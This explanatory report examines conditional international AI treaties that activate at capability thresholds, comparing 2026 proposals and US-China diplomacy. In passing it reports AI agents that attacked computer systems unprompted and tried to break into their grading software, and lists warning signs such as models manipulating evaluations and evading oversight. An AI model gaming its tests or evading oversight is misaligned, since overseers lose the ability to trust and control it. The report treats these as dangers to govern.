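# Conditional international AI agreements that activate at capability thresholds

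## What is a conditional AI agreement?

A conditional AI agreement is a treaty or looser pact that governments make now, but whose main restrictions on AI development begin only when an agreed sign of dangerous capability appears. No such agreement is in force, but there are proposals, such as the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Older treaties on weapons and pollution may or may not be good models.

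For example, two states, A and B, could sign an agreement today that lets companies in both countries continue developing AI as before until a system passes a test described in an annex. In the test, an AI system receives ten machine learning research projects, each of which would take a team of experienced researchers a year. It passes if it completes eight of them without human help. If a system built in A passed two years later, both governments would immediately have to stop anyone on their territory from training new systems above a stated size, until both agreed that they knew how to keep such systems under control. This would apply to B even if no company there had built a system that could pass.

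The two years before the pass are the dormant phase, when the agreement requires only monitoring and preparation. In the active phase that follows, the restrictions bind.

### The AI terms

Developers make an AI model by training it on data. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, which may total hundreds of billions or more, to improve its outputs. Nobody programs the model's abilities by hand, so the developer discovers many of them only by trying the model out, and an agreement about dangerous abilities therefore needs a test for them.

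Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training. An inspector who knows the hardware can estimate it with a multiplication:

training compute ≈ number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds of training

A compute threshold is a limit stated as a number of computing operations. For example, a training run on ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for 100 days, uses about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. A government can apply a compute threshold before a training run starts, when there is no finished model to test. But it is an imperfect substitute for measuring ability, because better methods get more ability out of the same number of operations.

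A capability evaluation measures a model's ability directly. Testers give the model tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a piece of software, and record how often it succeeds. A success is good evidence that the model can do the task, but a failure is weaker evidence that it cannot, since the same model might have succeeded with better instructions or tools.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Because the models that qualify change from month to month, drafters of legal texts need a firmer definition, often a compute threshold. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models, whatever its official name (Britain's is the AI Security Institute). These institutes are natural candidates to run the test in the annex, though B may not want A's institute to be the only judge.

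### The six parts

Any agreement of this kind needs a trigger, the event or finding that makes the restrictions begin. In the invented case, the trigger is a pass on the test, and the capability threshold is the level of ability that a pass represents. If the restrictions begin when a system that can do eight of the ten projects *exists*, they may take effect months before anyone knows. If they begin when testers *find* that a system can do so, a company can keep the agreement dormant by not submitting its best system, so the agreement must also require companies to submit their systems for testing.

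The next element is the determination, the formal decision on whether the trigger has been reached. For example, if an engineer in A restarted the system after it crashed during the sixth project, somebody has to decide whether that counts as human help, by a set date and on evidence that both governments can see. The agreement also needs a rule for when the deciding body splits evenly. Requiring a positive decision before restrictions begin favours whoever wants to continue training, while having them begin unless the body decides otherwise favours whoever wants to stop.

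The third part is the restrictions. In the example, they cover only the training of new systems above a stated size. Other drafters might forbid the release of existing systems, or the sale of the chips that run them. A workable text would also list what stays lawful, such as running older models or doing small safety experiments, and set rules for training runs already under way on the day of the determination. Otherwise, every developer would have a reason to start a large run early.

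The parties check each other through verification, which involves different work in each phase. During the dormant phase, they need reports of large training runs and access to new models for testing, so that they can tell when the threshold is approaching. During the active phase, they need assurance that nobody is training above the limit, which depends more on monitoring chips and data centres. The duties of the dormant phase bind from the first day, so a state that signs gives up some secrecy immediately in return for a promise about the future.

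States also need a release condition, under which the restrictions relax or end. A and B chose a weak one, because it requires both governments to agree that they can control the systems. Either government can therefore keep the stop in place indefinitely, perhaps for reasons unrelated to safety. A fixed expiry date would prevent that, but it would end the stop even if no one had learned to control the systems.

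Finally, the withdrawal terms set whether a party may leave, how much notice it must give, and whether it may still leave after the trigger. If parties could leave on a day's notice, the agreement would be of little use, because they are likely to be most tempted to leave just after the restrictions begin. Some governments would probably refuse to sign an agreement they could never leave.

### Thresholds and conditions that do other work

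Laws and treaties contain many thresholds and conditions, but most do not make an agreement conditional in this sense. The threshold in the invented case activates restrictions. Training a very large system was lawful in both countries until the pass, when it became unlawful in both.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also uses a threshold, but only to define which models an existing rule covers. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and its developer then has extra duties for that model, such as evaluating it and reporting serious incidents. When one company trains a model above the threshold, its competitors with smaller models take on no new duties.

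A condition for entry into force is also different, because it determines when a treaty becomes law. Such conditions usually concern the conduct of governments, not the state of a technology. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, for instance, cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. A conditional AI agreement would normally have such a condition too, and it would have to be met first. Until the agreement enters into force, states would not be bound even by the reporting and inspection requirements of the dormant phase.

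Obligations can also begin on a fixed date. The AI Act also uses this approach, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, regardless of what any model could do by then. A date is easy to verify and hard to dispute, but it isn't tied to the danger, which may arrive well before or long after it.

An agreement can contain both unconditional and conditional duties. For example, a treaty might require audits of all frontier models from the first day, but a pause in training only after an adverse finding. Whether the treaty as a whole is conditional depends on which duty is the main one. A pause burdens a developer far more than an audit does, so it seems fair to treat the pause as the main restriction and the treaty as conditional.

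A good objection is that one could rewrite the pause as a rule in force from the start: "no one may continue training a model that has failed its audit". An adverse finding would then bring one more model under an existing prohibition rather than activate a new one, much as the 10^25 figure brings models under existing rules in Europe. Many ordinary safety rules, such as vehicle inspection requirements, have this form, and people don't call them conditional bans.

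Whether an agreement is conditional depends on which parties a finding binds, rather than on how the treaty is worded. If an adverse finding about a model in country A stops only that model, the treaty is closer to a licensing scheme with international auditors. If the same finding also obliges country B to halt training, even though B's own models have passed every audit, it has changed the law for all parties, and the agreement is conditional in the full sense. For the trigger to be a capability threshold, the finding must also concern what a model can do, such as design a pathogen. A report that a company guards its models carelessly might lead to the same pause, but the trigger would then be the company's conduct rather than a model's capability.

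### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China, the two states whose participation would matter most, have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents. They have not agreed on a capability trigger or on any restrictions that one could activate.

The current US-China talks stem from a May 2026 summit in Beijing, where the two governments agreed to a new round of dialogue on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry described this as the first dialogue on AI between the two countries, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

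Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington on 24 September. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to set up a channel for incidents. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, so the dialogue is not limited to systems above some level of ability. The White House said both sides would use the term, but the Chinese government's own text, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout.

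Even the incident channel has no agreed trigger so far. After the summit, it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it, or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

American officials also did not present these steps as the beginning of something larger. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science and technology office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On the morning of the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is", and that China did too. Some hours later, Xi stood beside Trump and spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

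The most ambitious requests that week came from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. On 23 September he asked the UN Security Council for small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, followed by systems for governments to verify one another's commitments and a global alert system. Roytburg noted that this went further than the American proposal to China. Such verification would help a conditional agreement, but the ban would apply at once. In the United States, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. The accord, described in the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), is a set of voluntary domestic commitments and puts no obligation on any other state.

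Bessent gave a fuller account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November, before leaving for the third Trump-Xi meeting that year. He said the meeting would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release (Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This is perhaps the item now under discussion that is closest to what a conditional agreement would need, since two governments that test models in different ways will struggle to agree that one has passed. However, comparing methods does not commit either government to stop anything.

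The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A day later Bessent said the two had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) is vaguer. It records Xi's call for more communication on AI safety risks and for lasting human control, but doesn't mention military decisions. If Bessent's version is right, the understanding is a real limit on the use of AI, but it is unconditional because it applies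 now, however capable the system. It also doesn't restrict what either country can train.

Competition explains much of this caution. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said after the September summit that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together". ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that other analysts largely agreed, though some thought modest steps could lead to deeper ties. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and they still have to settle import duties and a tariff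 truce.

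## Which designs have been proposed?

The first proposals of this kind were for companies, not states. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme in which developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or mounting cyberattacks. If a developer finds one, it pauses some of its research and tells its competitors, who pause related work too. They resume only when adequate safety precautions are in place. A discovery at one company therefore stops work at others whose own models have shown no dangerous capabilities, just as a pass in country A stopped training in country B in the invented agreement.

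Alaga and Schuett described several versions, from voluntary to legally required. They saw antitrust law as a serious obstacle, since competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. This was still an obstacle in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. Leicht and Singer (2026) noted in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that some people thought the US president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating.

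In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and their co-authors recommended "if-then commitments" in the journal *Science*. Under such a commitment, a company states in advance what it will do if testers find a specified "red-line" capability in its systems. These commitments bind companies to each other less than coordinated pausing does, because each company makes promises only about its own systems. They are also more general, since the "then" can be any safety measure, such as better protection against theft, and not only a pause.

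*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that by early 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were all testing for some dangerous capabilities and referring to them in their risk policies. But a company can rewrite its own policy, and it cannot bind a competitor in another country. The reason for extending the approach to states is that a treaty could address both problems.

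Most treaty proposals from those years have no trigger in this report's sense, because their limits would apply as soon as the treaty took effect. The lowest compute threshold in the review by Scholefield and colleagues comes from Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who would regulate any model trained with more than 10^21 operations. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would reserve training above 10^23 operations for a joint international laboratory and forbid it entirely above 2.5 × 10^25. From the day it took effect, Bilge's treaty would ban the hundred-day run on ten thousand chips described earlier, which would use about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, regardless of what the resulting model could do.

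### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, extended the if-then idea from companies to states. Its proposed treaty has two versions that share a name but differ in substance.

The first design appeared in Time in November 2024. Its trigger is AI coming too close to loss of control, the point at which people could no longer direct or stop a system. All signatories would then halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders. They would have to include at least the United States and China, which would afterwards have an interest in checking each other and in making sure that nobody else built such a system. AI safety institutes would decide when AI had come that close, because they know how to evaluate models and, as public bodies, do not depend on the mostly private developers. The Observatory left it to the institutes to work out how close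 is too close.

The halt would exempt narrow systems built for one task, such as climate modelling or finding new medicines. Developers could also continue with a more general system if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control of it was below, "say, 0.002% per year". The article in Time describes this figure as the accepted limit for nuclear reactors.

That limit, one chance in 50,000 each year, is only an illustration. Scholefield and colleagues cite a different nuclear figure, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal of keeping the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 per year, which is five times looser. Core damage doesn't necessarily harm anyone outside the plant, whereas losing control of a very capable AI system might harm everyone, so it isn't obvious that either number is right for AI.

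The article applies the limit to each model separately. If fifty models each carried a risk of 0.002% a year, and the risks were independent, the total would be about 0.1% a year, or roughly 1% over a decade. A limit on the total would be much stricter, but governments would then have to divide the allowance among companies and countries.

Showing that a model meets any such limit is harder. Reactor engineers can base their estimates on decades of records on pumps, valves and operators, but nobody has comparable records of AI systems escaping control. Evaluations do not make up for the missing records. In 2025 Scholefield and colleagues quoted the British institute's own view that its tests could not certify a system as safe. If developers cannot meet the standard, no general system qualifies for the exception, and the halt covers nearly all frontier training.

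The second version comes from the recommendations at the end of Scholefield and colleagues' 2025 review. A compute threshold would determine which models need audits, but crossing it would not in itself stop development. The safety institutes would set and revise the threshold, and perhaps combine it with other measures. The institutes or other public bodies would evaluate each model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with enough access to examine its internal workings. They could also ask the developer for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are below a stated level. If the institutes found a model's risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to ensure that the model's development paused.

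Other duties would apply even without such a finding. Accredited private auditors would check the security and management of every developer above the threshold, and cloud providers would have to identify their customers and report how much computing each one used. States would check compliance through customs and financial records, satellite images, energy use, inspections and, if the technology proved workable, tracking devices in chips. These duties make even the dormant phase demanding, and a government that signed would need new laws long before anyone found a dangerous model.

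Under the 2025 paper, misuse by criminals or an ordinary malfunction could justify a pause, as well as the loss of control covered by the 2024 article. But the paper's pause is much narrower. Suppose the institutes find that a half-trained model in country A has learned to evade its operators. A and B would both halt potentially unsafe training under the article. Under the paper, A would pause that model, but a developer in B with a similar model a few weeks behind could continue until its own audit.

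Section one classified agreements according to which parties a finding binds. By that test, the article describes a conditional agreement in the full sense, while the paper describes something closer to licensing with international auditors. The two designs might have much the same effect if B's institute found the same fault at its next audit, but they would not if the institute were more lenient or its audits were months apart.

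The paper also doesn't specify what happens when the institutes are unsure whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. They "should be convinced" that it does not, but the duty to pause begins only when they determine that it does. Because evaluations are so uncertain, being unsure might be the most common outcome, and a drafter would have to decide whether training continues in the meantime.

Both versions also lack terms for withdrawal and a rule for disagreements between institutes. Neither specifies when a pause as a whole would end, although the Time article's risk limit implies a release condition for a single system. It is also unclear who would decide, because the article counts China among the countries with a safety institute, while Scholefield and colleagues write that China had no official national one and that five Chinese institutions shared the work.

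The proposal makes no exception for an international research laboratory, unlike many of the treaties the paper reviews. This keeps the rule simple and means no privileged group could keep building what everyone else had to stop building.

### A one-month convention

Forethought, a research organisation, has published a plan for restrictions that would last only a month, to give governments time to write longer-lasting ones. It calls the plan a work in progress, and the plan's author does not currently intend to develop it further.

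The trigger for the pause is the start of an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI speeds up technological development, including AI development, about as dramatically as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. A panel of leading experts would make the final decision on whether it had started, guided by benchmarks that could include tests of AI systems, figures for AI investment and general economic indicators.

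Forethought wants the threshold to come before AI poses a serious risk of taking over, and before one country has become far more powerful than the rest. Other countries could then still press the leader by conventional means, such as refusing to supply essential equipment or, in the extreme case, threatening nuclear retaliation. But the threshold should come late enough for politicians to see that an intelligence explosion is near, and for AI systems to give real help in the negotiations.

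The United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier AI development for one month once the panel had made its finding. During that month it would host a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they also paused, verifiably, and refrained from hostile acts such as stealing the weights of American models. (A model's weights are the numbers fixed in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.) The most important guests would be European countries and China.

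The delegates would draft a series of treaties. Some would cover AI itself, including limits on further development and rules about who may possess the most powerful systems. Others would deal with the consequences of very rapid progress, such as how to protect democracy when machines can replace soldiers and police officers, who may use resources in space, and what rights digital beings should have if any are sentient. The plan also covers the deuterium in the oceans, a possible fuel for fusion power.

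This is legally quite different from the Observatory's treaty because only the United States commits in advance. Other countries pause to gain a seat. That seat may not be worth much, as the United States would probably still make the main decisions. Forethought compares this with the founding of the United Nations, whose charter American officials largely wrote, and defends it as necessary to get the United States to agree at all.

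The short pause is the most attractive feature. A country more than a month ahead would still be ahead after a one-month pause, even if nobody else stopped. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports Amodei's estimate that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If so, an American pause that China did not join would usually use up at least a twelfth of the lead. A government might accept that loss. The pause could last longer than a month, though, because the delegates could extend the convention if they needed more time.

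A month is nonetheless very short for negotiating a dozen treaties on subjects that governments have barely discussed. Forethought replies that most of the work on a new constitution is often done well before the convention meets, and that a known future date for decisions would encourage similar preparation. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because the framers of a constitution usually know when they will meet, whereas a trigger is designed for cases where nobody knows the date in advance.

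If progress became explosive within days or weeks, delegates might arrive after the important events had happened. Forethought thinks such speed is very unlikely and suggests that, if countries agreed in time, the pause could begin automatically when the threshold was crossed. A reader commented beneath the plan that a panel might declare an explosion because of a benchmark score when progress was not exploding, or that everybody might wait for an explosion that never came while gradual dangers accumulated.

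The plan does not specify who would appoint the panel, how large a majority it would need, or how to verify a foreign pause that might have to begin within days. The appointments matter most because a panel of Americans chosen by the US government might easily start a pause in the US, but China would have no particular reason to join one on that panel's judgment.

### Warning signs and brakes

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, once led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that combats money laundering. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) takes that distrust as given and argues that the two governments are unlikely to agree soon on privacy, censorship or military AI. But neither benefits from losing control of a system that can copy itself, speed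 up the development of its successors, evade oversight or help someone cause a biological or cyber catastrophe.

It would be a mistake, in this view, to make any of those abilities the trigger, because once a system has them it may be too late to intervene. Wagman would have the parties agree on earlier signs. Possible ones are:

- rapid growth in how much AI research AI systems carry out on their own;
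- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations;
- sharp movement towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities;
- unusual increases in the use of computing power;
- development practices that leave people less able to see what autonomous systems are doing.

The parties would also agree in advance on which development steps to slow or pause if the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up. Because this condition depends on safeguards as well as capabilities, progress on safety could in principle keep the restrictions from starting even while models became much more capable. By the same logic, the restrictions could end once safeguards had caught up.

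Most of these signs concern a rate of change instead of a level. That helps with the problem of acting too late, but a rate needs a baseline. If a country doubles its computing capacity every year, officials who wanted to avoid a pause could call another doubling normal growth, while their counterparts could call it "unusual" and the start of a sprint. Each sign would need a number, a period and a source of data that both sides accepted.

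The last two signs concern a company's conduct, not a model's ability, so the trigger would only partly be a capability threshold. There is still good reason to include them, because a foreign government might be able to detect a surge in energy use, while only the developer can see an unreleased model's growing skill.

Without expecting perfect verification, Wagman aims to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that each government finds it sensible to comply.

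### Pacing the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published three days before that article, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and having outside evaluators confirm the result. Many people mistook the essay for a call for a pause, but he wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

The essay gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next ones. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A large group of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to break into the software that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire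 internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

The plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

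Amodei asks states to start coordinating now, without waiting for a finding about any model. He argues that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to act as agents or to deceive anyone significantly, so researchers would have learned little about those dangers by studying them. On this account, the time to slow down depends on what AI can do, and that time has already come. Capability is therefore arguably part of his case for acting now, not a condition in the agreement itself.

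China's foreign ministry first responded to the appeals by calling them "fearmongering", Leicht and Singer reported. Singer thought China's position might change if Chinese companies saw evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Leicht and Singer also noted that the industry had not agreed on what "paced" development meant. The term could refer to what models can do, how computing power is allocated, or how a company divides its resources between running current models and building new ones.

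*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". It restates the international step as American coordination with China on safety, together with continued export controls, and adds a set of partly conditional principles for laws on frontier AI companies.

In Parekh's summary, companies would have to assess risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, accept testing by the government or licensed third parties, and keep evaluators inside their labs. These duties are unconditional and would apply to every company at or near the frontier, whatever its models turned out to do. The testers could block a release or even internal training, but that power would presumably depend on what they found.

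A fourth principle concerns recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI models help to build better ones. A company with a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait before using it to improve future models. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a proposed wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could increase substantially. This conditional rule has a clear trigger, and the restriction ends on its own.

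The fifth principle is the closest to a capability threshold. According to Parekh, the law would set capability levels above which a company could not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security had improved to match. As in the plan for early warning signs, the restriction depends on both the model's capability and the safeguards, and better safeguards would lift it.

Both rules would apply to one country's companies and restrict only the model that reached the trigger. If an American lab reached it, its American competitors could continue with their own models, and a Chinese lab would have no obligations. Because a finding would bind only the lab whose model triggered it, both rules are forms of domestic licensing. Two governments could turn them into a conditional agreement by promising that a finding in either country would start the waiting period in both.

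Anthropic has voluntarily adopted some steps as experiments. When a model advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Parekh reports that no incident caused this delay, so it is set by date, and only the 14-day wait has a trigger.

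Häggström, who thinks Anthropic should stop altogether, considers 14 days far too short. If six more generations of models separated today's systems from ones that nobody could stop, six 14-day waits would add 84 days. The proposed legal period of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540. Both totals are probably too high, because they assume no progress during the waits. A company could still use its older models for capability research, so each wait would delay it only by the extra progress the new model would have made possible.

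The stronger complaint is that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait alone. Häggström regards this as a moral failure, since he thinks a company that believes it may be heading for disaster should delay whether or not others do. Anthropic's chief executive argues publicly for 60 to 90 days, but the company was willing to accept only about a fifth of that without a guarantee from its competitors. Governments may well behave the same way, which is the problem a conditional agreement is supposed to solve.

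### Other proposals from 2026

Several American writers have called for the preparation that a conditional agreement would need, but have not proposed the agreement itself. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published two weeks before the Washington summit, urged the two governments to establish a way to define urgent safety concerns. This would give them the beginnings of a shared trigger but would not commit them to act when it occurred.

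The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommended more technical work. It said Washington should use its dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines for managing the risks of rapid growth in AI capabilities, and both governments should prepare ways to verify compliance. It also said countries with national AI institutes should do similar work together. In a full agreement, this work would belong to the dormant phase. Starting before an agreement means neither government has to accept a restriction first, but either can drop the work at any time.

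In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) focuses more on getting China to agree and proposes that the United States threaten to throttle trade.

The table lists the terms of the main designs. The only design it includes from the November essay is the waiting period, which has the most definite terms.

| Design | Trigger | Who decides | Restriction | Duration | Required parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
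| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, article in Time | AI comes too close to loss of control | AI safety institutes | All signatories halt potentially unsafe training | Not stated | At least the US and China |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, paper by Scholefield and colleagues | An audit finds unacceptable risk in a model above the compute threshold | AI safety institutes | The state ensures that the model's development pauses | Not stated | At least the US and China |
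| Convention proposed by Forethought | An intelligence explosion begins | Expert panel, guided by benchmarks | The US pauses frontier development, and others pause in order to attend | One month, with possible extension | The US |
| Early-warning pact proposed by Wagman | Agreed signs show danger approaching faster than safeguards can keep up | The parties choose the signs in advance | Specified development steps slow or pause | By implication, until safeguards catch up | The US and China |
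| Waiting period proposed by Amodei | A company has a significantly more capable frontier model | A qualified agency can lengthen the wait | The company may not use the model to improve future ones | 60 to 90 days at first | None abroad, as this is domestic law |

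## Why agree now to restrictions that start later?

A government that expects dangerous AI within a few years wants restrictions soon. One that expects it much later, or never, has little reason to accept them. The main argument for a conditional agreement is that both can sign the same text without settling this disagreement. It rests on three premises:

- Premise 1: Governments disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive, and debate is unlikely to settle the matter in time.
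- Premise 2: A restriction that begins only when the danger appears costs a government little if the danger never appears.
- Premise 3: If the danger does appear, every party is better off with the restriction than without it.

If all three hold, governments with very different forecasts can each expect to gain by signing.

Premise 1 is fairly safe to assume. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites independent experts whose median dates for AI that automates AI research range from 2028 to 2033. It also cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. The rest gave a lower chance.

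Premise 2 is true of the restrictions but not of the dormant phase, when the parties already pay for reporting and inspections. Premise 3 depends on the kind of danger. Losing control of an AI system would threaten everyone, including the country that built it. But if a system were dangerous only because it gave its owner a military advantage, the owner might regard the danger as a benefit. The argument therefore works best for a trigger tied to a shared danger.

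### The argument in numbers

Suppose that two states would each lose 10 units by restricting frontier training, but the restrictions would prevent each from losing 20 if dangerous AI arrived. The restrictions work only if both states accept them. State A puts the chance that dangerous AI will arrive at 80%, and state B puts it at 20%.

| | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | 0.8 × 20 − 10 = +6 | 0.2 × 20 − 10 = −6 |
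| Conditional agreement | 0.8 × (20 − 10) = +8 | 0.2 × (20 − 10) = +2 |

B refuses to restrict now, so A gets nothing. Both sign the conditional agreement, because they lose the 10 only if the danger comes. Even A prefers it to restricting now, since A thinks there is a one in five chance that the restrictions would be unnecessary.

These figures assume that the parties always recognise the trigger in time. Let r be the probability that they do. If they recognise it too late, they pay for the restrictions and suffer the loss anyway, so a state that puts the chance of danger at p values the agreement at:

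p × (20r − 10)

This is positive only if r is above 0.5, whatever the state's forecast. A prefers immediate restrictions to the conditional agreement whenever r is below 0.875. If r were 0.7, the conditional agreement would be worth 3.2 to A and 0.8 to B. A could hold out for immediate restrictions, which it values at 6, but this would make sense only if A had a better than 53% chance of persuading B.

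B's gain is small and easily lost. If reporting and inspections reduce B's payoff by more than 2 units, B stays out even when the trigger is perfect. For a sceptical government, the burden of the audits, customer checks and inspections in the 2025 version of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty might well exceed the expected gain. False alarms also reduce the gain. If the trigger always caught real danger in time but had a 25% chance of starting the restrictions when there was none, B's expected gain would be zero.

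The example also leaves out rivalry. A state that expects to be ahead when the restrictions take effect may value its lead highly, and one that expects to be behind may sign mainly to hold the leader back. Either motive could change who signs, even if every state agreed about the danger.

### Objections to waiting

B may sign only because it expects the restrictions never to take effect. A reader of Forethought's plan for a convention suggested that some countries might make larger concessions for this reason. In the example, B promises to accept a loss of 10 but expects to lose only 2 on average, so its signature is weak evidence that it would comply.

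However, B's estimate may have changed by the time the restrictions start. If the trigger convinces B that the danger is real, the restrictions are worth 20 − 10 = +10 to it, provided that A also complies, so keeping its promise serves its interests. But if B's own scientists think the test is meaningless, B still puts the chance of danger at 20% and values the restrictions at −6. The trigger therefore has to convince even the most sceptical party. A convinced government might still have competitive reasons to break its promise. The dormant phase gives some early evidence of sincerity, because a government that won't report its training runs is unlikely to stop them later.

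Another objection is that the trigger may come too late. Scher and colleagues argue that researchers cannot reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities. They want training to stop before anyone builds such a system, because a ban on new training does not prevent the use of a finished model that can already cause a catastrophe. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control who runs models as well as who trains them, which requires more invasive measures. A model that could do AI research might also find more efficient methods that make up for limits on hardware.

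In the example, this means that r is low. Drafters can raise r by choosing an earlier threshold, as Wagman's early-warning pact does, but this will probably cause more false alarms. If f is the chance that the restrictions begin even though the danger never comes, B gains only when r is greater than 0.5 + 2f. With a 10% chance of a false alarm, r must exceed 0.7. A more cautious trigger can therefore satisfy A but leave B with nothing to gain from the agreement, and if the available tests are poor enough, no threshold will suit both.

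Waiting also gives countries time to invest in AI and come to depend on it. Scher and colleagues warn that AI chips will spread and become harder to track, and that governments may build large secret facilities. They thought such facilities probably did not exist in 2025, but estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and one million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, into China. The number of operations needed to reach a given ability has also been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, after a three-year dormant phase, a developer could match the hundred-day run described in section one with a 27th of the operations. The same ten thousand chips would finish in less than four days, leaving inspectors little time to notice.

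Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, thinks countries may already have missed their chance to stop. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he calls a conditional, verified slowdown the strongest version of the case for a pause, but expects it to fail because states now associate AI with survival and military advantage. Within a year of the United States tightening its controls on advanced chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone, which the controls were meant to prevent.

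If dependence on AI raised the cost of the restrictions from 10 to 15, r would have to exceed 0.75 for the agreement to be worth signing. At a cost of 20, neither state would gain even from a perfect trigger. This is a serious objection to a long dormant phase, but less of an objection to signing, because if B refuses to restrict now, investment will grow with or without an agreement. The parties could at least use the dormant phase to register chips and prepare data centres for inspection.

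Amir's most recent example can also support a conditional agreement. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. Anthropic could comply only by disabling them for everyone, and it noted that others could already reproduce the flagged vulnerability in rival systems. Amir takes this as evidence that knowledge is hard to contain once it has spread. But the order applied to only one company, and the fact that the vulnerability could be reproduced in rival systems is a reason for a finding about one model to trigger restrictions on everyone.

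An agreement to hold a conference later may only postpone the hard bargaining. Forethought describes its proposed convention as "buck-passing" and considers agreeing on substantive rules now the most compelling alternative. But it argues that later negotiators would understand events better and more governments would take the problem seriously. A declared starting point would also turn a gradual process into a single event, which politicians might find easier to act on.

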